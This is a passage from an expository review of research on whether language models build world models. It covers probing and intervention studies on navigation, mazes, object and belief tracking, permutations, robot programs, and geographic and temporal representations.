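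Supplying the model with the correct position at every step eliminated illegal moves from about two thirds of the rides that had them, but the gains on the other tests were smaller. More than a quarter of the detour rides still failed to reach their destination, and the compression score remained well below 1. Loss of position is therefore an important cause of the failures, but it may not explain all of them.

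In 2024, Vafa and colleagues also drew maps from trips whose origins and destinations followed the training distribution, and reported that these maps looked similarly incoherent. This result is harder to explain by unusually long trips.

The original criticism also holds under Vafa and colleagues' 2024 definition of recovering a world model, which requires a network to accept exactly the right continuations after every route. The random-walk network does not do that. The reanalysis does refute the inference from incoherent directions to an incoherent internal map. On the grades of evidence used for other experiments, this network's record of its position reaches "causally used", but the network does not use it reliably in new conditions.

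### Networks trained on shortest paths

The reply is much weaker for the other Manhattan networks. Beckmann and colleagues took their measurements on all three original networks and on two smaller ones trained on random walks.

| Network | Intersections identified with at least 90% accuracy | Intersections where teleporting usually works | Next intersection read by probe | Longer rides with no illegal move |
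|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 14.9% | 23.5% | 71.7% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 17.1% | 16.9% | 12.2% | 74.7% |
| Random walks, large | 99.6% | 94.0% | 89.2% | 91.5% |
| Random walks, small | 99.7% | 88.5% | 81.9% | 96.7% |
| Random walks, small, with next-latent prediction | 99.9% | 87.1% | 94.8% | 97.3% |

The networks trained on shortest paths had a working goal compass, which may explain how they planned good routes without an accurate map. They also had the lowest compression scores, so the 2024 tests correctly identified their maps as the poorest.

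The 12.7% figure depends partly on the method. In a separate experiment on the shortest-path network, a trained linear probe identified the current intersection 92.3% of the time, compared with 53.9% for the difference-of-means method. But teleporting succeeded in only 20.5% of scenes with the probe's directions, compared with 35.5% with the difference-of-means directions. The network's activations evidently contain much information about position, but there is less evidence that the network uses it.

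This matters for general language models because the text people write is closer to purposeful routes and championship games than to random walks. The faithful map in the random-walk network is therefore limited evidence that training on ordinary text would produce one. The random-walk network also had more training data, with about 40 times as many tokens as the shortest-path network.

The last row of the table concerns a different training method. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, point out that a transformer can look up any earlier token, so next-token prediction alone gives it little reason to summarise the past in its current activation. They added a second task. From the final-layer activation at one token and the next token itself, a small extra network must predict the final-layer activation at that next token:

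(hₜ, next token) → hₜ₊₁

Teoh and colleagues prove that if a network did both tasks perfectly, each activation would contain all the information from the past needed to predict the future. Beckmann and colleagues found that the method raised the accuracy of the street probes from 81.9% to 94.8% but reduced illegal rides only slightly.

That comparison relies on probes, and the intervention on streets gave a different result. When Beckmann and colleagues inserted an intersection and gave the network a move, the correct next intersection was among the top five for only 17.5% of streets in the network with the extra task, compared with 39.7% in the small network without it. They suspect the test suits these networks badly because it supplies only one earlier position, and they prefer to measure with probes. That explanation is reasonable, but it leaves mostly correlational evidence for streets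 in the smaller networks. Their paper is also a recent preprint about a single environment, in which every turn has exactly one result.

### Mazes

Experiments on mazes provide independent evidence that transformers can use a map. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on text that lists, in random order, which cells of a maze are connected, then gives a start and a target. The network had to output the path between them. Two of the networks solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes.

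In both, attention heads in the first layer gathered information about the two cells of each connection at the semicolon that follows it. Spies and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions chosen from a large set. Some of these directions corresponded to particular connections in the maze. Switching one on or off could change the network's path as if the maze itself had changed. Adding a connection worked better than removing one.

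The input spells out the maze, so these networks did not have to infer a map from routes as the Manhattan networks did. The result meets the standard for "causally used", but it does not show that the map was hard to read from the text. The two networks also encoded the map differently. One used a single direction for each connection, while the other combined a connection-specific direction with a general one for semicolons. Spies and colleagues think this explains why earlier attempts to edit such networks with a single probe direction failed.

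Their networks could also handle more connections than they had seen in training if the researchers switched on the extra ones directly in the activations. The networks failed when given the same larger mazes as text. As in Manhattan, the later layers could use a representation that the network did not reliably produce from an unfamiliar input. Language models can also form a representation from a prompt and then fail to use it.

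## Situations described in text: tracking objects and their states

Networks trained on game moves or routes show what next-token prediction can produce in a small, closed world, but not whether a model trained on ordinary text tracks the situations it reads about. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) studied this question in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, using BART and T5, two language models from around 2019. Each has an encoder, which reads the text, and a decoder, which writes the continuation.

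### Beakers and text adventures

Li and colleagues' first dataset, Alchemy, contains human-written instructions for draining, pouring and mixing coloured liquids, with a record of each beaker's true contents after every step. The second comes from TextWorld, which generates text adventures where a player opens doors and picks up objects, and the game engine supplies the true state. They fine-tuned the models to continue such texts, then froze the encoder and trained a linear probe on its activations.

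A short text in the style of Alchemy shows what the probe has to recover:

| Text | First beaker | Second beaker | Third beaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first beaker has 2 green, the second beaker has 1 green, the third beaker has 4 blue. | 2 green | 1 green | 4 blue |
| Drain 2 from the third beaker. | 2 green | 1 green | 2 blue |
| Pour the first beaker into the second. | empty | 3 green | 2 blue |
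| Drain 1 from it. | empty | 2 green | 2 blue |

No sentence says that the second beaker ends up with 2 green. A reader has to do the arithmetic and work out what "it" refers to, and anyone who copied the starting amounts would get all three beakers wrong. For the second beaker, the probe works as follows:

1. Run the encoder on the whole text and average its activations over the words "the second beaker has 1 green", which gives a vector v.
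2. Run the encoder separately on each possible statement about that beaker, such as "the second beaker has 2 green", and average the activations to get a vector p.
3. Score each statement by p·(Wv), where the matrix W is the only part that training adjusts. The statement with the highest score is the probe's answer.

In TextWorld the probe labels each statement true, false or unknown, because the player may not have explored everything yet.

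The activations at the opening words can encode the final contents because the encoder computes each activation from the whole text. Most current language models compute each activation only from the text up to that point, so they could not store this information there.

The table shows the share of objects whose state the probe got completely right and the share of texts in which it got every object right. The TextWorld figures for objects also include pairs of objects.

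| Source of the answer | Alchemy, objects (%) | Alchemy, whole texts (%) | TextWorld, objects (%) | TextWorld, whole texts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, pretrained and fine-tuned | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| T5, pretrained only | 74.1 | 4.3 | 94.3 | 38.9 |
| Best network fine-tuned without pretraining | 62.8 | 1.5 | 81.2 | 14.4 |
| Best network with random weights | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
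| Assuming that nothing changed | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |
| Guessing the most common final state | 32.4 | 0.0 | 81.8 | 1.8 |

T5's 75.5% on Alchemy is only 13 points above the "nothing changed" rule, so much of that score comes from beakers that nobody touched. The gap is clearer when whole texts are scored, though T5 gets only one Alchemy text in seven entirely right. Pretraining on general text contributes far more than fine-tuning, so the models did not learn this information mainly from the beaker texts. The results reach the "not trivially readable" grade.

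In Alchemy, the information about a beaker's state also seems to be mostly in the words that describe that beaker. Slides by Andreas (2021) break down the results by word. From the colour word in a beaker's own description, the probe recovered that beaker's final contents 74.3% of the time with BART and 67.9% with T5. From the colour word for the next beaker, the figures were 34.5% and 32.9%, hardly better than guessing the most common state. In TextWorld, however, the probe's score fell by only one to three points when it read an object's state from mentions of a different object.

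To test whether the decoder uses this information, Li and colleagues took two texts with the same opening description, followed by an instruction to empty the first beaker in one text and the second beaker in the other. They encoded the first text and replaced the activations for the second beaker's description with those from the other text. If the activations record the contents, the decoder's continuations should now be consistent with both beakers being empty, with no instructions to pour from, drain or mix either one. With T5, 75.4% of continuations were consistent after the edit, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two unedited texts. With BART, 57.7% were consistent after the edit, compared with 20.4% and 16.1%.

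The edit copies several whole activations from a text that has just mentioned draining the second beaker. A decoder that avoided recently drained beakers would respond in the same way. Andreas conceded a similar point in his 2024 talk, when a listener asked whether the probe detects a particular state or only something that co-occurs with it. He raised what he called a deeper question, whether the probe detects only what the text has said about an object. He thought this was probably true, but added that the activations also contain what those statements imply. Evidence for a world model depends on those implications, and an edit that separated "empty" from "just drained" would be a better test of them.

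*Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) evaluated what models predict instead of what a probe can read, and its results conflicted with the probing results. Either the models did not capture the world state or they did not use it. Giving models the true state during training improved both their tracking and the text they generated.

### Tying a property to the right object

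A text about two people or two beakers creates another problem. Suppose a text says that Alice's home is the French capital and Bob's is the Thai capital, naming the two countries but not the cities. To say where Bob lives, a model has to connect him with Thailand and not with France. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models of the LLaMA and Pythia families do this with *binding identifiers*, vectors that mark which words belong together. The network adds one to the activation of each country:

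activation for "France" = f(France) + b(0)

activation for "Thailand" = f(Thailand) + b(1)

Here f is the part that depends on the country, and b is an identifier that depends only on whether the pair comes first or second. Names get their own identifiers in the same way. When a question mentions Bob, the network retrieves the country whose identifier matches his.

Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference Δ = b(1) − b(0) by averaging over 500 texts. They then added Δ to the activation for "France" and subtracted it from the one for "Thailand":

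f(France) + b(0) + Δ = f(France) + b(1)

f(Thailand) + b(1) − Δ = f(Thailand) + b(0)

If the account is right, the model should now place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris, although neither country's own vector has changed. The table shows how often LLaMA-30B still gave the answer that fits the original text.

| Edit | First person (%) | Second person (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 100 |
| Swap the countries' identifiers | 0 | 3 |
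| Swap the names' identifiers | 0 | 1 |
| Swap both | 97 | 99 |
| Random vectors of the same length | 97–98 | 100 |

Swapping both sets of identifiers restores the original answers because each name again matches its own country. A general disruption of the network could not produce this pattern, so the result clearly meets the standard for "causally used".

The identifiers are partly independent of the text's topic. With three people, identifiers computed from texts about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy on the capitals task, compared with 88% for the task's own identifiers and about 33% for chance. Identifiers from short biographies gave only 47%. Two identifiers also have to be far enough apart. When Feng and Steinhardt moved one close to the other, accuracy dropped to the 50% expected by chance. The edits worked better in larger models. On one question-answering task, however, the model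 used a different mechanism.

Later work found that models do not rely on retrieval by order alone. According to *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), which covers nine models and ten tasks, retrieval by order works well for items near the beginning or end of a text but becomes unreliable in the middle. There the models also use a lexical mechanism, which finds the answer through the word paired with it, and a reflexive one, which points to the answer directly.

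In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025) use binding to read whole statements from a model's activations. Given a text such as "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist.", their method first probes each token for what it refers to, such as a person or a job, then uses the binding information to combine the tokens into the propositions WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist). Probes trained on simple templates also worked on short stories and Spanish translations of the same facts.

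The propositions decoded from the model's activations stayed true to the text in three situations where its answers did not: when the prompt contained instructions planted to mislead the model, when someone had trained a hidden trigger into it, and when gender stereotypes biased its answer. Feng and colleagues conclude that models often represent a text faithfully but answer unfaithfully. However, the method covers only a fixed list of properties, and the test texts describe situations in which those properties don't change.

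### What a character believes

Two characters may know different things about the same scene, so a model that answers questions about their beliefs needs more than one list of facts. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) tests this with short stories. In one, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. When the model is asked what each character believes the cup contains, the correct answer is "coffee" for Carla and "unknown" for Bob.

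In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, they traced the answer about Carla through four steps:

1. In layers 20 to 34, the activations for the characters and objects record their order, so Carla is the second character and the cup is the second object.
2. By layers 33 to 38, the activation for "coffee" contains the order of its character and object, along with its own order as the second drink.
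3. The question about Carla and the cup brings their order to the final token. Attention uses it to find the matching drink and retrieves "second drink", but not yet the word "coffee".
4. Between layers 52 and 56, attention uses "second drink" to retrieve the word itself.

Prakash and colleagues call this pattern a *lookback*. The network places a label next to some information and a copy of the label where it will use that information, then uses attention to match the two labels.

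Their clearest evidence comes from patching between two stories. In the second story, Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea, so the answer "tea" is the first drink. When they copied the final token's activation from this story into the original one after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 test cases. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer". That answer is wrong for both stories, but the account predicts it, because the copied activation encodes "first drink" and the first drink in the original story is beer.

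If the text adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, he should know about the coffee. The model uses another lookback here. Changing only the sentence about who sees whom affects the answer in layers 10 to 23, and changing only the question and answer tokens affects it after layer 31. Between those ranges, only changing both together affects the answer, as we would expect if the network were matching two copies of the same label there. Prakash and colleagues could not determine exactly what the network retrieves at this step, because several possibilities look the same with only two characters.

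The same mechanism also appeared in two other models and on a second set of stories. But all the experiments used stories about which the models had already answered correctly, so they explain successes better than failures. Each container is also filled only once, so the models never have to replace an old fact with a new one.

### Boxes whose contents change

Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster introduced the standard behavioural test in 2023, and it requires a model to track changes in objects' states. A text lists the contents of seven boxes and then describes up to twelve operations, such as "Remove the jar from Box 2", and the model has to say what each box contains. The test separately scores boxes that no operation affected, because a model can get those right by copying the opening description.

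Models of that period showed some ability on this test, and *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) found that training on program code helped. These results suggested that tracking requires several billion parameters and a lot of training on code. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) disputes both points. In more natural stories, models with fewer than a billion parameters tracked objects better than the human participants, who made many mistakes. Training on code may therefore help less with tracking in general than with the boxes test, whose instructions resemble a program.

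These scores don't show how the models arrive at their answers. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, examined the boxes task, mostly in CodeLlama-13B. They trained probes on the last token of texts that end with "Box 1 contains the". Probes trained to identify which box an object was in were right less than 30% of the time for objects mentioned in the text, where chance is about 12%. Probes trained to detect whether an object was in Box 1 were right nearly 90% of the time, where chance is 50%. The earlier contents of Box 1 also did not show up in earlier layers, which they would have if the network worked through the operations in order.

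So the model seems to collect the relevant facts about a box when asked about it, rather than keep a running record of all seven boxes. The resulting representation is still a world model of that box in the weak sense.

Removal works by a shortcut. The model does not take the jar out of a particular box. It marks the word "jar" as removed, which lowers its chances of appearing in any answer. When Tang and colleagues erased this mark from the object's token, the model listed the object again, while erasing the corresponding information at the box number had no effect. In the original test the shortcut never fails, because each object appears in only one box. They wrote new texts in which it should fail:

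| Text | CodeLlama-13B drops the object (%) | Llama-3.1-70B drops the object (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. Box 3 contains … | 84 | 49 |
| There is a pill in Box 0 and in Box 3. Remove the pill from Box 0. Box 3 contains … | 56 | 27 |
| The peach is in Box 1. Remove the peach from Box 1. Put the peach in Box 0. Box 0 contains … | 62 | 1 |

Unlike the pill example, the hat example is slightly unfair, because the instruction contradicts the description and a reader might reasonably wonder which is wrong. Erasing the mark restored the missing object in 59% to 74% of the failures with hats and pills, which is good evidence that the mark caused those failures. With the peach, erasing it fixed only 24% of CodeLlama's failures, probably because the model also has to get the order of the two operations right.

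These models date from 2023 and 2024, and they answered without writing out any reasoning steps. Tang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning helps because it splits a long text into shorter parts. Today's leading systems usually reason in writing, so the failure rates may not apply to them.

### Shuffled objects

In the boxes task, the text names every object that moves. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained models on permutations, which are instructions for rearranging a row of objects without naming them. Each instruction lists the objects' new positions. Applied to ABCDE, the instruction 42315 moves the first object to position 4 and the fourth to position 1, and leaves the others in place, giving DBCAE. If 12534 comes next, the order becomes DBAEC.

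The task looks artificial, but with five or more objects it is as hard as a large family of other tracking problems, and one can translate any of those into it. Li, Guo and Andreas considered four ways in which a transformer might combine a series of permutations. For eight of them, these would work as follows:

| Algorithm | Method | Layers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Apply one permutation after another | 7 |
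| Parallel | Combine all of them in a fixed number of layers | The same for any length |
| Associative | Combine neighbours into pairs, pairs into fours, and fours into eight | 3 |
| Parity-associative | Work out first whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, then find the rest by combining neighbours | About 3, after a fixed number for parity |

The associative method works because grouping makes no difference. Combining a₁ with a₂ and a₃ with a₄, then combining the two results, gives the same order as applying the four in turn. The parity shortcut works because every permutation can be built from swaps. The instruction 42315 takes one swap (odd) and 12534 takes two (even), so their combination is odd, which rules out half of the 120 possible orders of five objects.

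Each algorithm predicts a different pattern across layers. If a model uses the associative algorithm, for example, a probe should be able to read the current order for the first two positions in the text after one layer, the first four after two layers and the first eight after three. Li, Guo and Andreas found only the associative and parity-associative algorithms, using probes, patching, attention patterns and the models' errors. Models learned different algorithms in different training runs, although a suitable preliminary task could steer a model towards either one. The parity-associative algorithm was sometimes much less reliable on long sequences.

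In both algorithms, activations in the early layers represent how a stretch of instructions would rearrange any starting order, and only later layers represent the resulting order. Neither algorithm replays the events one at a time. These models were also trained specifically for the task. Tang and colleagues found no such layer-by-layer computation when general-purpose models did the boxes task, and they suspect that the named objects make it unnecessary.

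*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) ranks tracking problems by how much an update depends on what came before. Facts that never change, such as where Alice lives, are at the bottom. Updates that set a value outright are next, as when "Put the watch into Box 1" sets the watch's location. A permutation of five objects belongs at the top because its result depends on the whole previous order. Success with the boxes is therefore weak evidence of success with permutations.

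### Keeping the text and changing its meaning

Even with a linear probe, the activations may record only the words, and the probe itself may compute the contents of a beaker from that record. Jin and Rinard (2023) devised a test for this in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*.

They used Karel, a teaching language in which a program steers a robot around a grid. Their version has five commands: move, turn right, turn left, put down a marker and pick one up. They generated 500,000 random programs of six to ten commands. Each training text shows five pairs of grids, one before and one after the program runs, followed by the program, but never the grids in between. A transformer with 350 million parameters learned to predict the next token of these texts, and by the end it wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of grids.

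As the model wrote each command, Jin and Rinard ran the unfinished program to find where the robot would be. They trained probes to recover the robot's position, the direction it faced and whether an obstacle was in front of it. The combined score was 63.2% for a linear probe and 82.3% for one with two hidden layers. Over the second half of training, the scores rose along with the share of correct programs. Before most of this rise, the model had already learned to vary its programs like those in the data, which suggests that it learned form before meaning.

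They also looked for states that the program had not reached yet, with weaker results. The best probe for the state two commands ahead scored 77.3%, but assuming that the robot's current state would not change scored 75.6%. For the state one command ahead, that assumption scored higher than every probe.

To separate the model's contribution from the probe's, they gave the commands new meanings. For illustration, suppose that "move" and "turn right" exchange meanings, and that the robot starts at (0, 0) facing north with no obstacles nearby:

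| Command in the program | State with the original meanings | State with the exchanged meanings |
|---|---|---|
| move | (0, 1), north | (0, 0), east |
| turn right | (0, 1), east | (1, 0), east |
| move | (1, 1), east | (1, 0), south |
| move | (2, 1), east | (1, 0), west |

Only the probe's labels change, while the program, the language model and its activations stay the same. If the activations recorded only the commands and the starting grid, a new probe could learn to interpret that record with the exchanged meanings about as well as with the original ones. In Jin and Rinard's experiments, the probes for alternative meanings did worse. The activations must therefore contain something that fits the original meanings better than the alternatives.

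Jin and Rinard make the most direct attempt so far to separate semantics from syntax. They hold all of the syntax fixed and vary only the rules that connect it to a situation. Jabberwocky sentences, by contrast, change the words, and Acevedo and colleagues' method of subtracting averages separates a sentence's structure from what the sentence shares with its translations, rather than from the situation it describes. Jin and Rinard's comparison is also fairer than a control task with random labels, because the alternative states follow from the program just as systematically as the real ones.

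The choice of alternative meanings matters. If "turn left" and "turn right" exchanged meanings instead, the robot's new path would mirror the original wherever no obstacle interfered. A probe could then do well by reversing the original state, even if the model represented only that state. The prompt may also favour the original meanings, since it shows the grid after the program has run. For a correct program, that grid matches the end of the original path but usually not the end of the alternative one. This could explain part of the difference for states near the end of a program, but it is a weaker explanation for those in the middle.

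Despite its name, a "semantic probing intervention" does not alter the model's activations, so the result belongs under "not trivially readable" rather than "causally used". The Decoder quotes Rinard as saying that the model "develops an internal model of the simulated reality". The experiment supports this for three facts about a robot following programs without loops or conditions, but it does not show that the model uses those facts when it writes the next command.

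In a follow-up, *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard (2024) use a causal model of how the text was produced and ask whether a language model has learned the causal model's hidden variables. They tested this in the same grid world, where they know those variables exactly. Nobody has such a causal model for ordinary prose, and nobody can swap the meanings of its words as cleanly as those of the five commands.

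## Places, dates, colours and plausibility: representations of the actual world

The beaker stories and robot programs contain the information a model needs to work out the situation, but a prompt containing only the word "Marseille" does not include the city's location. If the model's activations encode the city's latitude, the model must have learned it during training, from text about the city and the places around it.

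### A map and a timeline in Llama-2

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tried to extract a literal map of the world from a language model. They collected six sets of names with known coordinates or dates, ran each name through Meta's open Llama-2 models, and saved every layer's activation at the name's last token. They trained linear probes on these activations to predict the latitude and longitude, or the date.

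The probes used *ridge regression*, which chooses the matrix W that minimises

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

Each row of A is the activation for one name, and the same row of Y holds that name's true coordinates or date. The second term penalises large weights, which makes it harder for a probe with thousands of adjustable numbers to memorise its training set.

Gurnee and Tegmark scored the probes on names they had not been trained on, using R²:

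R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. A probe with a negative score does worse than guessing the average. The table shows results from activations 60% of the way through the layers.

| Names | Number | What the probe predicts | R², 7 billion parameters | R², 70 billion parameters |
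|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | Latitude and longitude | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | Latitude and longitude | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | Latitude and longitude | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | Year of death | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | Release date | 0.788 | 0.885 |
| *New York Times* headlines | 28,389 | Publication date | 0.564 | 0.746 |

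Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Probes with a hidden layer did little better than linear probes, so the information seems to be encoded linearly. Asking the model for a place's location before giving its name made almost no difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered accuracy. The poor result for New York is unsurprising, since most of the schools, churches and bridges on that list are obscure.

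### Countries or coordinates

Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a probe could draw this map even if the model had none. Suppose the model represents only which country a place is in. The probe learns from true coordinates, so it can work out each country's average position and predict that for every place there. Four cities show how well this would do:

| City | True latitude | Prediction from country alone |
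|---|---|---|
| Lille | 51 | 47 |
| Marseille | 43 | 47 |
| Nairobi | −1 | −2.5 |
| Mombasa | −4 | −2.5 |

The R² of these predictions is about 0.99, although they don't distinguish the north of France from the south.

To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes without any places from one country and then tested them on that country. They measured the error for each place as the fraction of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was. Random predictions would give an average of 0.5. For the largest model, the average error was 0.071 when the country was in the training data and 0.164 when it was not. The probes tended to place a missing country in the right direction relative to the others but at the wrong absolute position. Leaving out a whole century of historical figures barely changed the error (0.115 against 0.119),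 though this is an easier test because the probe has usually seen the centuries on both sides of the missing one.

They call the result weak evidence that the model represents space. A model might also represent groups that cross borders, such as Scandinavia or the tropics, and a probe could use these to place a country that was not in its training data.

### Weak evidence that the model uses the map

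Gurnee and Tegmark then looked for individual neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe. In the smallest model, one such neuron's activity had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model prompts ending in "was written in 19" for one song, one film and one book. Fixing the neuron at different values changed the decade the model predicted.

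They also set single neurons to zero and listed the contexts where this worsened prediction most. For one "space neuron", these included "one of the oldest cities in", where the next word was "Europe". For another, most of the contexts described tropical climates.

The interventions are too limited to support Gurnee and Tegmark's claim that the existence of these neurons is very strong evidence that the model uses spatial and temporal features. Three titles are a tiny sample, and a list of the worst-affected contexts doesn't show how much a neuron matters in general. Gurnee and Tegmark also didn't move a city to new coordinates in the activations and check whether the model's answers about it changed to match. Beckmann and colleagues later ran a test of this kind with the taxi in Manhattan. On this evidence, the world map reaches only the "readable" grade.

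In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported a stronger causal result in a deployed model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". When the researchers replaced its internal representation of Texas with that of California, it answered "Sacramento". The prompt doesn't mention Texas, so the model supplied the state itself and then used it to find the capital. This meets the "causally used" grade, but only for information about which state a city belongs to, which a model can represent without having a map.

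### How word counts come to contain a map

The main objection to these findings is that word co-occurrence statistics already contain a map of the world. Places near each other tend to share a language, a climate and a history, so writers describe them with many of the same words. In 2009, Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan showed that such statistics encode the relative locations of cities. Louwerse and Nick Benesh later did the same for Middle-earth, using *The Lord of the Rings*. In their paper on defining world models, Li and colleagues use Gurnee and Tegmark's map as an example of a representation that may not be "learned" in their sense, because the data may already have contained it.

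Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, show how this happens mathematically. They start from *word embeddings*, the fixed word vectors that older systems such as word2vec and GloVe produce. Training makes the dot product of two words' vectors approximate a measure of how often the words appear together:

M(i, j) = (P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)) / ½(P(i, j) + P(i)P(j))

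Here P(i, j) is how often words i and j appear near each other, and P(i)P(j) is how often they would do so by chance. M is 0 if they appear together as often as chance predicts, 1 if they do so three times as often, and −1 if they do so a third as often.

Suppose that, in some body of text, the name of each season appears near itself three times as often as chance, near the seasons before and after it exactly as often as chance, and near the opposite season a third as often. The values of M are then:

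| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Spring | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Summer | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Autumn | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) have exactly these dot products. They lie on a circle in calendar order, although the only input was a table of word counts.

The example works because M depends only on how far apart two seasons are in the year. Karkada and colleagues found that the same is approximately true of the months in Wikipedia. They prove that whenever co-occurrence depends only on distance, the vectors are made of sine and cosine waves, with the slowest waves largest. Months then form a circle, and years form an open curve. A linear probe can recover a word's position by adding up a few of the waves, and using more waves makes the result more precise.

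These predictions closely matched both word embeddings and the activations of a large language model. For the 48 contiguous US states, Karkada and colleagues assumed that how often two states appear together depends only on the distance between their centres. This assumption reproduced the broad geographical patterns in the model's activations.

The geometry does not depend on any particular set of sentences. Word embeddings still arranged the months in a circle when researchers deleted all the counts of months appearing with other months. Other words supply the information, since "ski" appears more often near "December" and "beach" more often near "August". *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) explains a similar finding for analogies, in which the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is near "queen" even after researchers remove the relevant word pairs from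 the text.

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory to other symmetries, which lead to other shapes. The extended theory reproduces the spherical arrangement of stars and other celestial objects that researchers had found in large language models.

The proofs cover word embeddings, but language models also use context. "May" can be a month or a verb, and a fixed vector mixes the two meanings. Karkada and colleagues found that when a prompt made clear that "May" was a month, the language model's representation of the months became more circular from layer to layer.

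### Colours and grounded concepts

Early research on colour used smaller models. In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues asked whether a model trained only on text could encode the perceptual structure of colour. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick studied how models' concepts relate to *grounded* concepts, which are tied to something outside language, such as a direction in space. Gurnee and Tegmark cite both studies as evidence that language models' representations reflect perceptual and conceptual structure.

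Later work found that language models arrange hues in a circle, like a colour wheel. Karkada and colleagues suggest that text statistics may also explain this, though their experiments cover only time and space. This is plausible because people probably mention orange alongside red and yellow more often than alongside blue. It would mean that a model can reproduce the structure of human colour perception from how people write about colours.

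### How much of the map word vectors can recover

If co-occurrence statistics already contain a map, a language model's probe score is informative only when compared with the score those statistics alone can achieve. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, made this comparison on two of Gurnee and Tegmark's datasets, using the same type of probe and the same split of names into training and test sets. The baseline represents a name by averaging the fixed vectors of its words, so no network processes the name.

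One weakness of averaging is that the words in a name may not identify the place. Paris in Texas and Paris in France share a word whose vector mostly reflects the French city. Barenholtz therefore added a second baseline, Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate vector for each Wikipedia article. Like the word vectors, these are fixed, but each belongs to one known place or person.

The table covers the 5,984 places and 4,707 historical figures in the test set that have such a vector. Pythia-2.8B is a small open language model.

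| Source of the prediction | Places, R² (latitude / longitude) | Places, median error (km) | Year of death, R² | Year of death, median error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors, averaged | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
| Wikipedia2Vec word vectors, averaged | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
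| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

Averaged word vectors account for roughly half to two thirds of the variation in location, and article vectors for nearly four fifths. On year of death, the article vectors are statistically indistinguishable from Llama-2. But they have an advantage because the probe receives the right article for each name, whereas a language model has to identify which place or person the name refers to. They also come from Wikipedia, the source of the datasets. Barenholtz therefore treats them as proof that fixed associations can carry this much information, not as a fair comparison with a language model.

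Barenholtz also looked for the words that carry this geographic information. The names of places farther east have vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "organising" and "centred", while the names of places farther west are closer to those of American universities such as Purdue. The names of southern places are closer to "dengue" and "Madagascar". A probe can combine many such clues into a rough estimate of a place's coordinates.

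### What the language model adds

Llama-2's median error is less than a third of the article vectors' error, but its R² is only about 0.1 higher. This is because, as the four cities illustrate, R² on this dataset mostly measures whether a probe can tell countries apart. Predicting the average position of each place's true country gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. For year of death, knowing the century is enough to get an R² that rounds to 1.

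Ordering places correctly within a country is a better test of a map. Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from both the predicted and the true coordinates, then correlated the remainders. For latitude, the correlation was 0.36 for Llama-2, 0.25 for the article vectors and 0.07 for GloVe. No source ordered historical figures well within centuries, where the highest correlation was 0.14. Barenholtz concludes that the language models' advantage lies mostly in sorting places into the right country and people into the right century, and that richer word associations would also improve this sorting.

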